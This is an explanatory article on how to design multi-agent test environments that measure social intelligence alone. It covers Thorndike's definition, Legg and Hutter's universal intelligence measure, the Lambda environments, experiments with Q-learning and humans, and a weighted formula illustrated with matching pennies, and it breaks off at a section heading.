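# Measuring social intelligence in isolation: how to design test environments in which only social ability is needed

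## What would it mean to measure social intelligence on its own?

Social intelligence is the ability to deal well with others by working out what they are likely to do and acting on it. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people for about a century. Other researchers look for it in apes, and AI researchers now want to measure it in machines. All of them face the same difficulty, which is that a task involving other agents nearly always requires other abilities too, and a single score combines them all.

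In the RoboCup competition, teams of robots play football against each other. Suppose one robot runs to the wrong spot and misses a pass, and its team loses 1–0. The robot may have misread what its teammate meant to do, or it may have read its teammate correctly and misjudged the path of the ball. The score is the same in both cases, so it is not evidence of how well the robot understands other players. One remedy is to build test environments in which mistakes like misjudging the ball cannot happen or cannot affect the result, so that a bad result most likely comes from misreading other players.

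### Agents, environments and games

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. An *agent* is anything that perceives and acts, such as a person, a chimpanzee or a program. An *environment* is the world it acts in. At each step the agent receives an *observation* (what it can perceive at that moment), chooses an *action*, and gets a *reward*, a number that represents how well it is doing. When several agents share an environment, they all go through this cycle at the same time, and each agent's reward can depend on what all of them did.

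*Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2018), a technical report first issued in 2014, defines an environment separately from the agents in it. Each environment has numbered *slots* for agents to fill. Noughts and crosses has two slots, and the report's version of RoboCup has ten. A *line-up* lists which agent fills each slot. The *evaluated agent*, the one being tested, takes one slot, and the tester fills the others from a *population* of possible opponents and teammates. The tester can therefore change the other agents while keeping the game the same.

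The choice of the other agents in a test can matter as much as its rules. The two researchers point out that lions are well prepared to predict and chase zebras but may do less well with other animals. A score for social intelligence is therefore always relative to the other agents in the test.

A *test* is a finite sample of episodes, each with an environment, a slot and a line-up. The tester runs each episode for a limited number of steps and averages the evaluated agent's rewards. The environments come from a set called the *environment class*.

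Game theory, the mathematical study of such interactions, sorts games by how the players' rewards relate. In a *zero-sum* game the rewards add up to zero, so whatever one player gains the others lose. Two players can then only compete, but with three, two can work together against the third. In a *common-interest* game everyone receives the same reward, and the only problem is coordination. Many games fall between these two types.

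Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo combine common interest within *teams* and pure competition between them in one environment. A team is a fixed group of slots that always receive identical rewards. In a zero-sum match between a team of two and a team of three, if each of the two earns 1/4, each of the three must earn −1/6, so that the team totals of 1/2 and −1/2 cancel.

### From Thorndike's definition to a performance definition

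The classic definition of social intelligence comes from Thorndike (1920). His *Harper's Magazine* article, *Intelligence and Its Uses*, divided intelligence into a mechanical kind for things like boats and lathes, an abstract kind for words, numbers and laws, and a social kind. He defined social intelligence as the ability to "understand and manage men and women, boys and girls", and so to act wisely in dealings with people. He thought people were fairly consistent within each kind but uneven between them, so the best mechanic in a factory might fail as a foreman.

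He was pessimistic about testing it, though. He doubted that pictures could stand in for people, as in a test where a child looks at photographs of faces and says which lady is worried. He thought most social intelligence appears only in "a genuine situation with real persons", where someone has time to respond and can use their face and voice. This makes social intelligence hard to isolate, because a genuine situation calls on a good deal else as well.

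Thorndike's wording does not carry over easily to animals or programs, and words like "manage" and "wisely" need definitions of their own. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo generalise his definition by measuring social intelligence as performance, the weighted average of the rewards an agent gets across a wide range of environments that contain other agents. A cold agent that collects good rewards therefore scores higher than a generous, open and outgoing one that collects poor rewards.

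They set sociability and generosity aside partly because these traits do not necessarily lead to better results. They also want a measurement that follows directly from the definition of social intelligence. Many existing tests are instead based on behaviours that decades of experiments have associated with social cognition. Researchers who study animals check, for instance, whether a subject makes eye contact or recognises itself in a mirror, although no definition of social intelligence implies either task.

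The performance definition is closer to Thorndike's view than it looks. He expected a successful politician to do well as a salesman or a confidence man, and added that the same person would need "certain accessory traits" to be a good parish priest. The definition also doesn't penalise kindness, because a generous agent earns more when its partners reciprocate.

A drawback of this definition is that anything that raises rewards counts towards the score, including fast legs and good eyesight. Isolating social ability therefore depends entirely on the choice of environments and population.

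That choice also changes the score. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2025) distinguish *performance*, which depends on both the agent and the set of tasks, from *ability*, which belongs to the agent and should stay the same when the tasks change. In their example, the language model Llama-3.1-405B got 62% right on a set of questions dominated by knowledge of natural science. If the hardest questions were each repeated 500 times, its average would drop below 40%, but its estimated ability, 4.3 on their difficulty scale, would not change. By that standard, the 2014 definition describes a performance, because an agent's score changes whenever the tester reweights the environments.

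### Specificity and generality

Psychometrics, the science of mental testing, uses the term *validity* for whether a score means what people take it to mean. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), following the psychologist Samuel Messick, explains that validity belongs to an interpretation of scores, not to the test itself. For example, it is valid to interpret the result of a football match as a measure of who plays better football, but not as a measure of social intelligence.

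Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo split validity into two requirements: a measure should cover the whole of the intended ability (*generality*) and nothing else (*specificity*). They also call a measure that covers too little "too specific", which uses the word in a different sense. Messick calls the failure to meet the first requirement *construct under-representation* and the failure to meet the second *construct-irrelevant variance*, where a "construct" is the attribute that a test is meant to measure. One form of the second failure is *construct-irrelevant easiness*, in which something outside the construct makes a task easier for some candidates. For example, a robot with a very hard shot might win matches without using any social ability.

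AI tests often require abilities other than the one they are meant to measure. Zhou and colleagues rated the demands of 20 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that one meant to test logical reasoning, based on civil service examinations, also required considerable competence in several other areas.

A test doesn't measure general ability if it is so narrow that a specialist can master it. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, played chess well but was useless for other problems. Testing an agent against only one type of opponent carries the same risk, because the agent can learn that type's habits. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo therefore want the other players to vary too, and to include random players, players with fixed habits, learners, humans, and agents of both low and high social intelligence.

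The two requirements are in tension. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. With no ball to track or board to search, the players do almost nothing except guess what the other will show, although a good memory and skill at spotting patterns in a sequence still help. This makes the game a fairly specific test of social ability, but a very narrow one. It involves no teammates or negotiation, so an agent could play it superbly and still be hopeless in a group.

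We could add what is missing, such as partners, a space to move in, objects to share and some way to send messages, but each addition brings its own demands. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo concede that any environment with a space in it tests some spatial intelligence, and messages in ordinary language would test language ability. With enough additions, the test would again require a mix of abilities, much as football does.

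A tester can reduce the trade-off by using many bare games instead of one rich world, which covers more social skills without bringing in physics. Bare games probably can't cover every social skill, though, because some, like following a partner's gaze to an object, require a space to look around in.

### Reliability and discriminant validity

A test can also go wrong by being noisy. *Reliability*, as Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Instrumental Properties of Social Testbeds*, use the word, is how close a test comes to the value it is trying to estimate. They measure the error as the average squared difference between the test score and the true value, and this splits into two parts:

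error = (average score − true value)² + variance of the scores

Suppose an agent's true value is 0.5, and repeated tests give scores that average 0.6 with a variance of 0.04. The mean squared error is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The 0.01 is the squared bias, which suggests that the tester samples the wrong episodes or cuts them off too early. The 0.04 is the variance, which usually shrinks with more episodes. A single football match is a poor test because one small decision or a lucky bounce can change the result.

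More matches would help with that but would not solve the original problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, notes that a benchmark can produce the same score repeatedly while systematically missing part of what it is meant to measure. Similarly, a thousand RoboCup matches would give a very consistent score, but it would still measure a mixture of abilities.

One way to detect whether a test measures a mixture of abilities is to compare its scores with those from other tests. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) states that a language-model benchmark's scores should correlate with scores from tests of similar things (*convergent validity*) and only with those (*discriminant validity*). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematics benchmarks, whose scores should agree somewhat if they all measure mathematical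 reasoning. Likewise, a test of social intelligence should agree with other social tests, and it would be suspicious if it ranked agents just as a maze-solving test does.

Noise lowers the correlation between tests, which makes them look more distinct than they are. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities (in the psychometric sense, roughly how well a test correlates with a repeat of itself). If a social test and a spatial test correlate at 0.6 and each has a reliability of 0.7, the corrected correlation is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, and the two tests are measuring much the same thing. This does not prove that the social test is faulty, because the two abilities may go together in the agents tested.

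AI researchers often skip these checks. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that more than half had a contested definition of what they measured or none, and *EvalSafetyGap* reports that only 16% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

### The goal set in 2014

Before their 2014 report, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo had worked on tests of general intelligence, and with a colleague they had tried placing other agents inside one. The extra agents affected performance, but the environments still tested other abilities too. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo concluded that measuring social intelligence in isolation requires "an appropriate environment class where only social intelligence is needed" or, failing that, a class in which the degree of social intelligence needed "can be fine tuned".

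The strong form requires a class of environments, so one game like matching pennies would not be enough. Doing well in them must take only social ability. An agent may have other abilities, but they must not improve its results.

The weaker form allows a test to require some non-social abilities but tries to hold those demands constant. In robot football, for example, a tester could keep the pitch and ball the same while making teammates' intentions easier or harder to read. If a robot does much worse as its teammates get harder to read, its eyesight is unlikely to be the cause, even though the game requires eyesight throughout. This works only if changing the teammates doesn't change the other demands.

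The authors did not expect even the strong form to hold literally. They admit that some contamination is very difficult to avoid, and Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo repeat this in their 2015 paper. The authors ask that the other abilities play a minor role or "are taken for granted for all agents". An ability plays a minor role if agents can differ in it without much effect on their scores, whereas a tester can take an ability for granted if every agent has enough of it, however essential it is. For example, matching pennies requires players to tell heads from tails, but no ordinary adult will lose because they can't.

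The second allowance depends on who takes the test. A tester can assume that human footballers can see the ball, but not that robots can. This complicates the authors' larger ambition of a test that works for any species or machine, because the wider the range of agents, the fewer abilities a tester can take for granted.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) call for tasks that isolate each of ten cognitive faculties, and they list social cognition among the areas where existing benchmarks leave large gaps. They also class it as a *composite* faculty, which combines more basic faculties such as perception, memory and reasoning. If they are right, no test could require social intelligence and nothing else. It makes more sense to isolate social intelligence as the reason for differences in score. One agent should score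 higher than another because it deals better with the other agents, and a general advantage in sight, memory or planning should not be enough to produce the gap.

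## Why do general intelligence tests say so little about social ability?

The general intelligence test that Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo worked on before 2014 hardly measured social ability, though it should have measured it along with other abilities. When they added more agents, scores fell sharply for reasons that had little to do with social ability.

### Universal intelligence

The theory behind their test comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They went through definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

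Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.

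There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. An agent that prefers simple explanations should do better on average, and it will if simple environments have more weight.

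The weights fall quickly with complexity, from 1/8 for a 3-bit environment to 1/1024 for a 10-bit one. Suppose agent A scores 0.8 in the 3-bit environment and 0 in the 10-bit one, while agent B scores 0.7 and a perfect 1. A's total from the two environments is 0.8/8 = 0.1, and B's is 0.7/8 + 1/1024, or about 0.088, so B ranks lower despite its perfect score in the more complex environment.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the measure with a series of simple agents. The lowest-scoring agent acts at random. The second keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, and scores higher than the chess specialist Deep Blue. The third also remembers its previous move. The fourth also looks two steps ahead, so it can solve a puzzle about a playground slide, where resting at the bottom gives a small reward, climbing gives none, and sliding down afterwards gives a large one. Each improvement is in learning,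 memory or planning, and none of the examples requires another agent.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the definition's link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the weights. Hibbard, in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, shows that the measure is unbiased only if we constrain the *reference machine*, the idealised computer whose programming language determines how long each description is. No program can calculate K exactly, so Legg and Hutter call their formula a definition and leave the test for later work. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on building one in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

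### Why a random world is usually empty

The measure barely reflects social ability because of its weights. A program that describes a world with other agents has to specify how those agents behave. Suppose a bare game takes 50 bits to describe, and an opponent that can predict other players takes another 1,000. Adding the opponent divides the game's weight by 2^1000, a number with 302 digits. An agent could win or lose every match against this opponent with no visible effect on its universal intelligence.

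These figures are invented, and there may be a way around them. Short programs can produce complicated results, so a simulated universe with simple laws might eventually contain living things. Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, accept that some random environments would contain life, and that a few would contain intelligent life. But they put the probability of such environments at almost 0 for many reference machines. Realistic physics would not guarantee anyone to interact with either, since Mars has real physics but no inhabitants.

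The choice of reference machine could change this. If a programming language had a one-word command for "shrewd negotiator", worlds full of shrewd negotiators would have short descriptions and large weights. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that finding such a machine is much like defining a set of social environments directly. The designer would still have to decide which other agents belong in the test, and a universal measure was supposed to make that decision unnecessary.

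Hernández-Orallo and colleagues cite a comparison of human children with chimpanzees which suggests that social ability does not simply rise and fall with other abilities. The two groups had similar abilities with space, quantities and causes, but the children had better social skills. A test made up only of physical problems would miss the main difference between them.

### The Lambda environments

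Sampling environments by these weights causes problems even for a test that isn't meant to measure social ability. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues explain in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* that an environment with a complexity of 1 would come up half the time. Other likely environments give the same reward whatever the agent does, so they can't distinguish a good agent from a bad one. In *A (hopefully) Unbiased Universal Environment Class for Measuring Intelligence*, Hernandez-Orallo (2010) proposed an environment class, Λ (Lambda), that avoids these problems.

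A Lambda environment resembles a small board game with an irregular board. The board is a graph, meaning a set of *cells* with arrows between them, and each arrow is an action that moves an agent from one cell to another. An agent can always stay put, and it can reach any cell from any other. The board is irregular because a square grid would favour humans and other animals with a built-in sense of direction, as well as programs with built-in routines for distance.

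Rewards come from two special agents, Good and Evil. In the working versions of the test, an episode goes like this:

1. A program generates a random board and a random sequence of actions, such as 203210200. Good and Evil both follow this sequence and start it again when it runs out.
2. The program puts Good, Evil and the evaluated agent in random cells. Good and Evil cannot share a cell.
3. At each step, all three move. Good leaves a positive reward in its cell, and Evil leaves a negative one.
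4. The evaluated agent collects whatever reward is in its own cell, which is then empty.
5. Uncollected rewards lose half their value at each step, so Good and Evil leave fading trails behind them. (An early version deleted old rewards at once.)
6. At the end, the program averages the evaluated agent's rewards over all the steps.

Scores run from −1 to 1. Good and Evil behave alike, so an agent that moves at random is as likely to collect Evil's rewards as Good's, and its expected score is 0. An environment with this property is *balanced*. Balance makes scores easy to interpret, since an agent needs some skill to stay clearly above 0.

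Good and Evil hardly count as other agents in the social sense. The original design let them run any program and react to events, but randomly generated programs were so unsophisticated that the researchers found it very hard to get any social behaviour from them. When Good follows a fixed sequence of moves, predicting its next move is a pattern problem, much like continuing 2, 4, 6, 8.

### The 2011 comparison of humans and Q-learning

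The researchers first tried the test on *Q-learning*, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It keeps a table with a row for every situation it can observe and a column for every action. Each entry estimates how much reward will follow if it takes that action in that situation. After every step, the algorithm corrects one entry:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

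γ sets how much future rewards count, and α sets how fast the estimates change. The researchers used α = 0.05, so each correction closes only a twentieth of the gap. Q-learning therefore needs many encounters with a situation before its estimates are good.

For machines, the test gave sensible results. *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011) compared Q-learning with three fixed strategies over 10,000 steps on an eight-cell board. An "oracle" that foresaw Good's next position scored about 0.83, and Q-learning scored about 0.625. A "trivial follower", which steps into Good's cell whenever Good is next to it, scored close to 0.5, and a random agent scored 0. Across hundreds of other boards, Q-learning did worse as the environments became more complex, as expected.

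The comparison with humans was less successful. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) tested 20 people aged 20 to 50 from a university department, including PhD students, researchers and teaching staff. Each person did the same seven exercises as Q-learning, on boards of three to nine cells, with 20 steps on the smallest board, 80 on the largest and 350 in all. The screen showed Good and Evil as neutral symbols, so people had to find out which was which.

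The humans averaged 0.237 (standard deviation 0.150) and Q-learning averaged 0.259 (standard deviation 0.122). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.506). Both did worse in more complex environments, with a correlation between complexity and reward of −0.257 for humans and −0.444 for Q-learning.

With only 20 people, the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, it is hard to believe that Q-learning, which relies on a lookup table, is about as intelligent as university staff. The researchers wrote that they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and concluded that the test was probably not general enough.

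They mainly suspected the way they had chosen environments. They argued that favouring simple environments rules out rich interaction, even on the rare occasions when a complex one comes up. They wanted a new selection with more social abilities, more reactive agents, and more tasks in which knowledge builds up over time.

Missing social ability was thus only one possible explanation. The researchers had also tuned Q-learning for this kind of board by trying 400 combinations of settings, with 1,000 sessions for each. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues add that the environments were simple enough for Q-learning to handle with a table, and that the exercises were independent, so people could not apply what they learned in one to the next. We can't tell from the 2011 data which of these mattered most.

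### The 2012 experiments with several agents

*On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) describes the group's next experiments, from 2012, which put more agents in each environment. They used 100 environments, each with nine cells and six agents. Three agents were the oracle, the trivial follower and the random agent. The other three were learners: Q-learning and two variants of it, *SARSA* and *QV-learning*. SARSA corrects its estimates using the action it actually takes next, while Q-learning uses the best one available. QV-learning also estimates how good each situation is overall.

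Each agent first played alone. The oracle did very well, the follower settled slightly above 0.5 and the random agent averaged 0. The three learners learned slowly and got close to the follower only after about 10,000 steps.

Then all six competed on the same board, and agents that landed in the same cell split its reward equally. This left much less reward for each agent, since six agents that shared everything evenly could average at most 1/6, or about 0.167. The oracle scored lower than it had alone, and the follower gained almost all of what the oracle lost. The learners' scores fell to the level of the random agent's. The test was no longer balanced, because the random agent now scored slightly below 0 as the others took most of the positive rewards and left the negative ones.

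The follower's score shows that the oracle had left something for the learners to collect. To check this, the researchers removed both the oracle and the follower. With only the random agent present, the learners still did not reach 0.02 in 10,000 steps. The researchers then removed the random agent too and ran the three learners for 100,000 steps. Q-learning and SARSA eventually got close to 0.2, and QV-learning reached about 0.1.

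That recovery is hard to interpret because the researchers both removed the random agent and allowed ten times as many steps in the same run. The scores are also not directly comparable with the solo scores, because three agents that share evenly can get at most 1/3 each. Together, the learners earned about 0.5, roughly what the follower had earned by itself.

For the cooperative version, the researchers pooled all the rewards and gave every agent the average. With six agents on the board, the learners did no better than before. With three learners and the random agent, results were even worse than in competition, even though the agents were no longer working against each other. This is probably because a pooled reward carries little information about an agent's own move. Suppose one of four agents steps on a reward of +1, another steps on −1, and the other two find nothing. All four receive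 (1 − 1)/4 = 0, so the agent that moved well cannot learn that it did.

In a long run without the random agent, cooperation gave slightly better results than competition. SARSA gained most, followed by Q-learning, while QV-learning did less well.

In the last experiment, a team of two Q-learning agents played against a team of two SARSA agents. Neither team did significantly better. Within each team, one agent usually scored around 0.13 while its teammate stayed near 0, and the researchers could not tell what role the weaker one was playing. Part of this gap may exist because they listed each team's better result first, which would produce a gap even between two equally good agents with different luck.

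### Why the learners collapsed

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues blame the size of the learners' tables. For these learners, a situation specifies which cell each agent is in. On a board with nine cells, there are 9 × 8 = 72 ways to place Good and Evil, and each further agent multiplies the number of situations by nine. The table below compares these counts with the learners' scores when they played alone or competed.

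| Agents besides Good and Evil | Possible situations | Steps | Learners' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learner | 648 | 10,000 | Approaching 0.5 |
| Three learners | 52,488 | 100,000 | Near 0.2 (two), about 0.1 (one) |
| Three learners and the random agent | 472,392 | 10,000 | Below 0.02 |
| All six agents | 38,263,752 | 10,000 | Similar to the random agent |

The counts are upper limits, since some situations may never come up. Even so, a learner with 10,000 steps can see only about 2% of 472,392 situations, and it needs to see each one many times. It also can't apply what it learned in one situation to a nearly identical one. If it knows how to catch Good and the random agent then moves to a different cell, the learner has to use a new row of the table and learn how to catch Good again.

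All of this could happen without any failure to understand other agents. The random agent has no plans or habits to work out, and a leaf blowing around the board would have enlarged the tables just as much. A learner that could tell which parts of the scene to ignore would have scored higher without being any better at dealing with others. The researchers suggest trying algorithms that replace the table with a function, because these might give different results. They had also tuned the learners' settings for solo play, which may have made the collapse worse.

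The three learners may have posed a more social problem for one another, because each one's behaviour changed as it learned. But they also enlarged one another's tables, and the scores reflect both effects.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues are more hopeful. They suggest that it may be possible to measure social intelligence with opponents less intelligent than the evaluated agent, because even unintelligent agents made the test much harder. They had been looking for ways to approximate the Darwin-Wallace distribution, which fills tests with agents that have done well among other agents, and the results suggested that this might take fewer rounds of selection than they had feared.

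They also proposed repeating the comparison with humans on these more crowded boards. They guessed that people would still cope where the learners' performance had collapsed, and that this would reveal the real difference between the two. People probably would do better, but they could do so simply by ignoring an agent that moves at random, which takes selective attention and very little insight into others.

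The trivial follower's results are a further reason to doubt that the crowded boards tested social ability. It steps towards Good if Good is next to it, otherwise moves at random while avoiding Evil, and ignores all other agents. In the six-way competition it beat all three learners, even though they could see where everyone was.

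## How can social intelligence be written as a formula?

In their early experiments, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo added agents to boards designed for a single player. Their 2014 definition keeps Legg and Hutter's weighted sum of rewards but gives the other agents separate weights. A tester can then choose the games and the players separately and see how the score depends on each.

### An environment without agents

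An environment, written μ, has six parts:

- **A**, the actions available in each slot
- **O**, the observations possible in each slot
- **R**, the rewards possible in each slot
- **ω**, a function that gives the probability of each observation, given everything that has happened so far
- **ρ**, a function that does the same for rewards
- **τ**, the division of the slots into teams

In repeated matching pennies, each slot has two actions (heads and tails) and two possible rewards (1 and −1). Each player observes the other player's previous move, or nothing in the first round. If the coins match, slot 1 gets 1 and slot 2 gets −1. If they differ, the rewards are reversed. The division into teams is {{1}, {2}}, meaning two teams of one.

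This description doesn't specify which agents are playing. An agent, written π, is a separate rule that gives the probability of each action based on the observations, actions and rewards so far in its own slot. The rule can be a fixed pattern of behaviour or a learning algorithm.

To run a game, the tester needs a line-up of agents. A line-up with a gap is a *line-up pattern*. In the pattern (∗, Anna), for example, the evaluated agent replaces the star and plays against Anna. The same agent can fill several slots, so an agent can play against a copy of itself.

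### Teams

Teammates always receive identical rewards. In 2015, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo added that this must hold whichever agents are playing. Otherwise, two opponents who happened to draw every game would count as a team.

The reward function therefore determines which players are teammates and which are opponents. If both players of matching pennies earned 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, they would be teammates, even though the coins and moves stayed the same. Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, consider this version useless for evaluating agents, because both players can settle on the same side of the coin.

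The two researchers introduced teams to give agents a reason to cooperate. If nothing links the agents' rewards, competition and cooperation may both be pointless. In a zero-sum game, agents have a reason to compete, but they cooperate only if some ally against the rest, which the researchers thought unlikely among agents with little social intelligence. Sharing a reward within a team gives even simple agents a reason to help each other from the start.

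The drawback is that an agent also gets credit for its teammates' work. The Shapley value, a tool from game theory, divides a group's earnings according to each member's contribution, but Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo chose to reward all members equally. A poor player with four excellent teammates will therefore score well. Comparisons between agents can still be fair if they all play with the same teammates, although one player in five may not change the team's result much.

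### The weighted sum

The social intelligence of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ w_M(μ) × Σ w_S(i, μ) × Σ w_L(l) × R_i(μ[l ← π])

The first sum runs over the environments, the second over the slots i of each environment, and the third over the line-up patterns l that can fill the remaining slots. The last term, R_i, is the average reward per step that π can expect in slot i when the agents in l occupy the others. Each of the three weights represents a decision by the tester:

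- **w_M** sets how much each environment counts. If zero-sum games have most of the weight, the score mainly reflects competition.
- **w_S** sets how much each slot counts. In football, it could make playing in goal count as much as playing in attack, or exclude goalkeeping altogether.
- **w_L** sets how much each group of teammates and opponents counts.

If each set of weights adds up to 1 and every reward lies between −1 and 1, the score also lies between −1 and 1.

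The researchers simplify the third weight by giving a line-up the same weight in every environment and by calculating that weight as the product of its agents' weights. Suppose a population has two agents, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and a game has two slots. A pair of the first agent gets a weight of 0.81, a pair of the second gets 0.01, and a mixed pair gets 0.09 in each order. The tester then needs only one number per agent to describe the whole population. These simplifications also mean that two agents who have trained together can't get extra weight as a pair, and an expert footballer can't count for more in football than in chess.

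The formula also treats teammates and opponents alike. Very capable agents make a game easier for the evaluated agent when they are teammates and harder when they are opponents, and these effects can cancel out in the total. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo distinguish *competitive* social intelligence, which is doing well when others compete for the same rewards, from *cooperative* social intelligence, which is doing well when others share them. They suggest that a tester could use separate populations for teammates and opponents.

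### An example with matching pennies

Suppose the only environment is repeated matching pennies, and the evaluated agent always takes slot 1, so it wins 1 for a match and loses 1 for a mismatch. The population has two members, each with a weight of 0.5. The *constant player* always shows heads, and the *alternator* starts with heads and switches every round.

Three agents take the test. The *copier* shows whatever its opponent showed in the previous round. The second always shows heads. The *pattern learner* shows whatever its opponent showed two rounds earlier, which lets it pick up patterns that repeat every two rounds.

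Against the constant player, all three agents eventually win every round. Against the alternator, the copier is always one round late, so it loses every round. The agent that always shows heads wins half the rounds, and the pattern learner wins them all. In the long run, the copier scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. The table gives all the scores, both for these equal weights and for weights of 0.9 for the constant player and 0.1 for the alternator.

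| Evaluated agent | Against the constant player | Against the alternator | Score with equal weights | Score with weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Always heads | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Pattern learner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The new weights raise the copier's score from 0 to 0.8, though its behaviour hasn't changed. It now looks nearly as good as the pattern learner, whereas with equal weights it looked no better than a player who tosses the coin, since random play averages 0 against any opponent.

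The ranking of the agents can change too. If a player that always shows tails replaces the alternator and the weights are equal, the copier scores 1 and the agent that always shows heads drops to 0. The pattern learner's perfect score also depends on the choice of opponents. Against a player that repeats heads, heads, tails, tails, it loses every round after the opening ones, because each of that player's moves is the opposite of the one it made two rounds before.

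The slot weights also affect the scores. In slot 2, a player wins when the coins differ, so with the original population the pattern learner would score −1 there. If both slots counted equally, all three agents would average 0. An agent could score 1 in both slots if it predicted the same pattern but noticed from its rewards that it had to avoid a match in slot 2, and so showed the opposite side there.

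Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use three simple players to show that a tester can't always avoid choosing weights by ranking agents according to who beats whom. When trying to match, player A always shows heads. Players B and C both open with tails, and from then on B keeps showing whatever its opponent opened with, while C keeps showing the opposite. When trying to avoid a match, each player reverses the moves that its rule gives. Over both roles, B beats A and draws with C, but C loses to A, whereas a consistent ranking would have C beat A too.

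Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also discuss a ranking by levels, in which an agent reaches a level only by defeating every opponent up to a given complexity. Under this ranking, a very strong agent that deliberately loses to one particular simple opponent falls to the bottom level, even if it beats almost every other opponent. The researchers therefore find average results more meaningful, but averaging over infinitely many possible opponents requires deciding how much each one counts.

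### From the definition to a test

The definition may cover infinitely many environments and endless games, so a test can only sample from it. The tester multiplies each episode's result by its three weights, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the weights used.

How often the tester picks an episode is separate from how much it counts. The tester chooses the weights to reflect what they mean by social intelligence, and the sampling probabilities to get a good estimate from few episodes. An opponent with a low weight may still be worth using often if it is especially informative. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo also assign probabilities to whole sets of episodes, so that a tester can favour varied sets over ones full of near-duplicates. If neither the agents nor the environment involve chance, repeating an episode is pointless because the result will be the same.

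The researchers say that the weights and the probabilities may be equal, but when episodes can repeat, a tester must be careful not to apply the weights twice. Suppose a tester draws ten episodes in proportion to the weights 0.9 and 0.1, and gets nine with the constant player and one with the alternator. A plain average gives the copier its correct long-run score of 0.8. If the tester multiplies by the weights again, the constant player's share of the total rises from 90% to almost 99%, and the copier's score becomes about 0.98. A tester who samples in proportion to the weights should therefore leave them out of the average.

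Short episodes cause another error. Suppose the pattern learner opens with tails twice, because it has no earlier moves to go by. In a four-round game it then averages 0 against the constant player and 0.5 against the alternator, for a score of 0.25 with equal weights. The agent that always shows heads scores 0.5, so the test ranks it above the pattern learner. Over 100 rounds, the pattern learner scores 0.97 and ranks first. No fixed length is long enough for every agent, since an agent could play one way for 10,000 rounds and then change.

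### Tasks that need no social ability

The matching pennies example requires no insight into another mind. The constant player and the alternator never react to anything, so a lamp that stays on and a lamp that blinks could replace them. An agent that predicted the lamps would get the same score of 1, which would still count as social intelligence under the formula.

The formula allows environments with only one slot. If every environment has one slot and Legg and Hutter's weight of 2^(−K(μ)), the sums over slots and line-ups disappear, leaving their measure of universal intelligence with average rewards in place of total rewards. A test made up entirely of single-agent mazes would therefore fit the definition.

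Adding a second agent slot doesn't necessarily make an environment test social ability. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo imagine two agents in separate, identical mazes, neither aware of the other. The tester could reward each agent for its own escape, or make the rewards sum to zero, which would nominally make the agents opponents. The tester could also give both agents the average of their results, which would nominally make them a team. If one escaped and earned 1 while the other failed and earned 0, both would receive 0.5. Each agent's score would then depend on the other's result, but the only ability involved would be escaping a maze.

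The researchers accept this and call their equations a "skeleton" for the definition. The social content has to come from the choice of environments and population, and they propose separate measures of whether agents affect one another's actions and rewards, and whether agents benefit from anticipating one another. The formula only partly defines social intelligence, because two testers could both use it correctly and measure entirely different abilities. Its main use is to make testers state their choices, so that others can see why their scores differ.

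### Which rewards should count most

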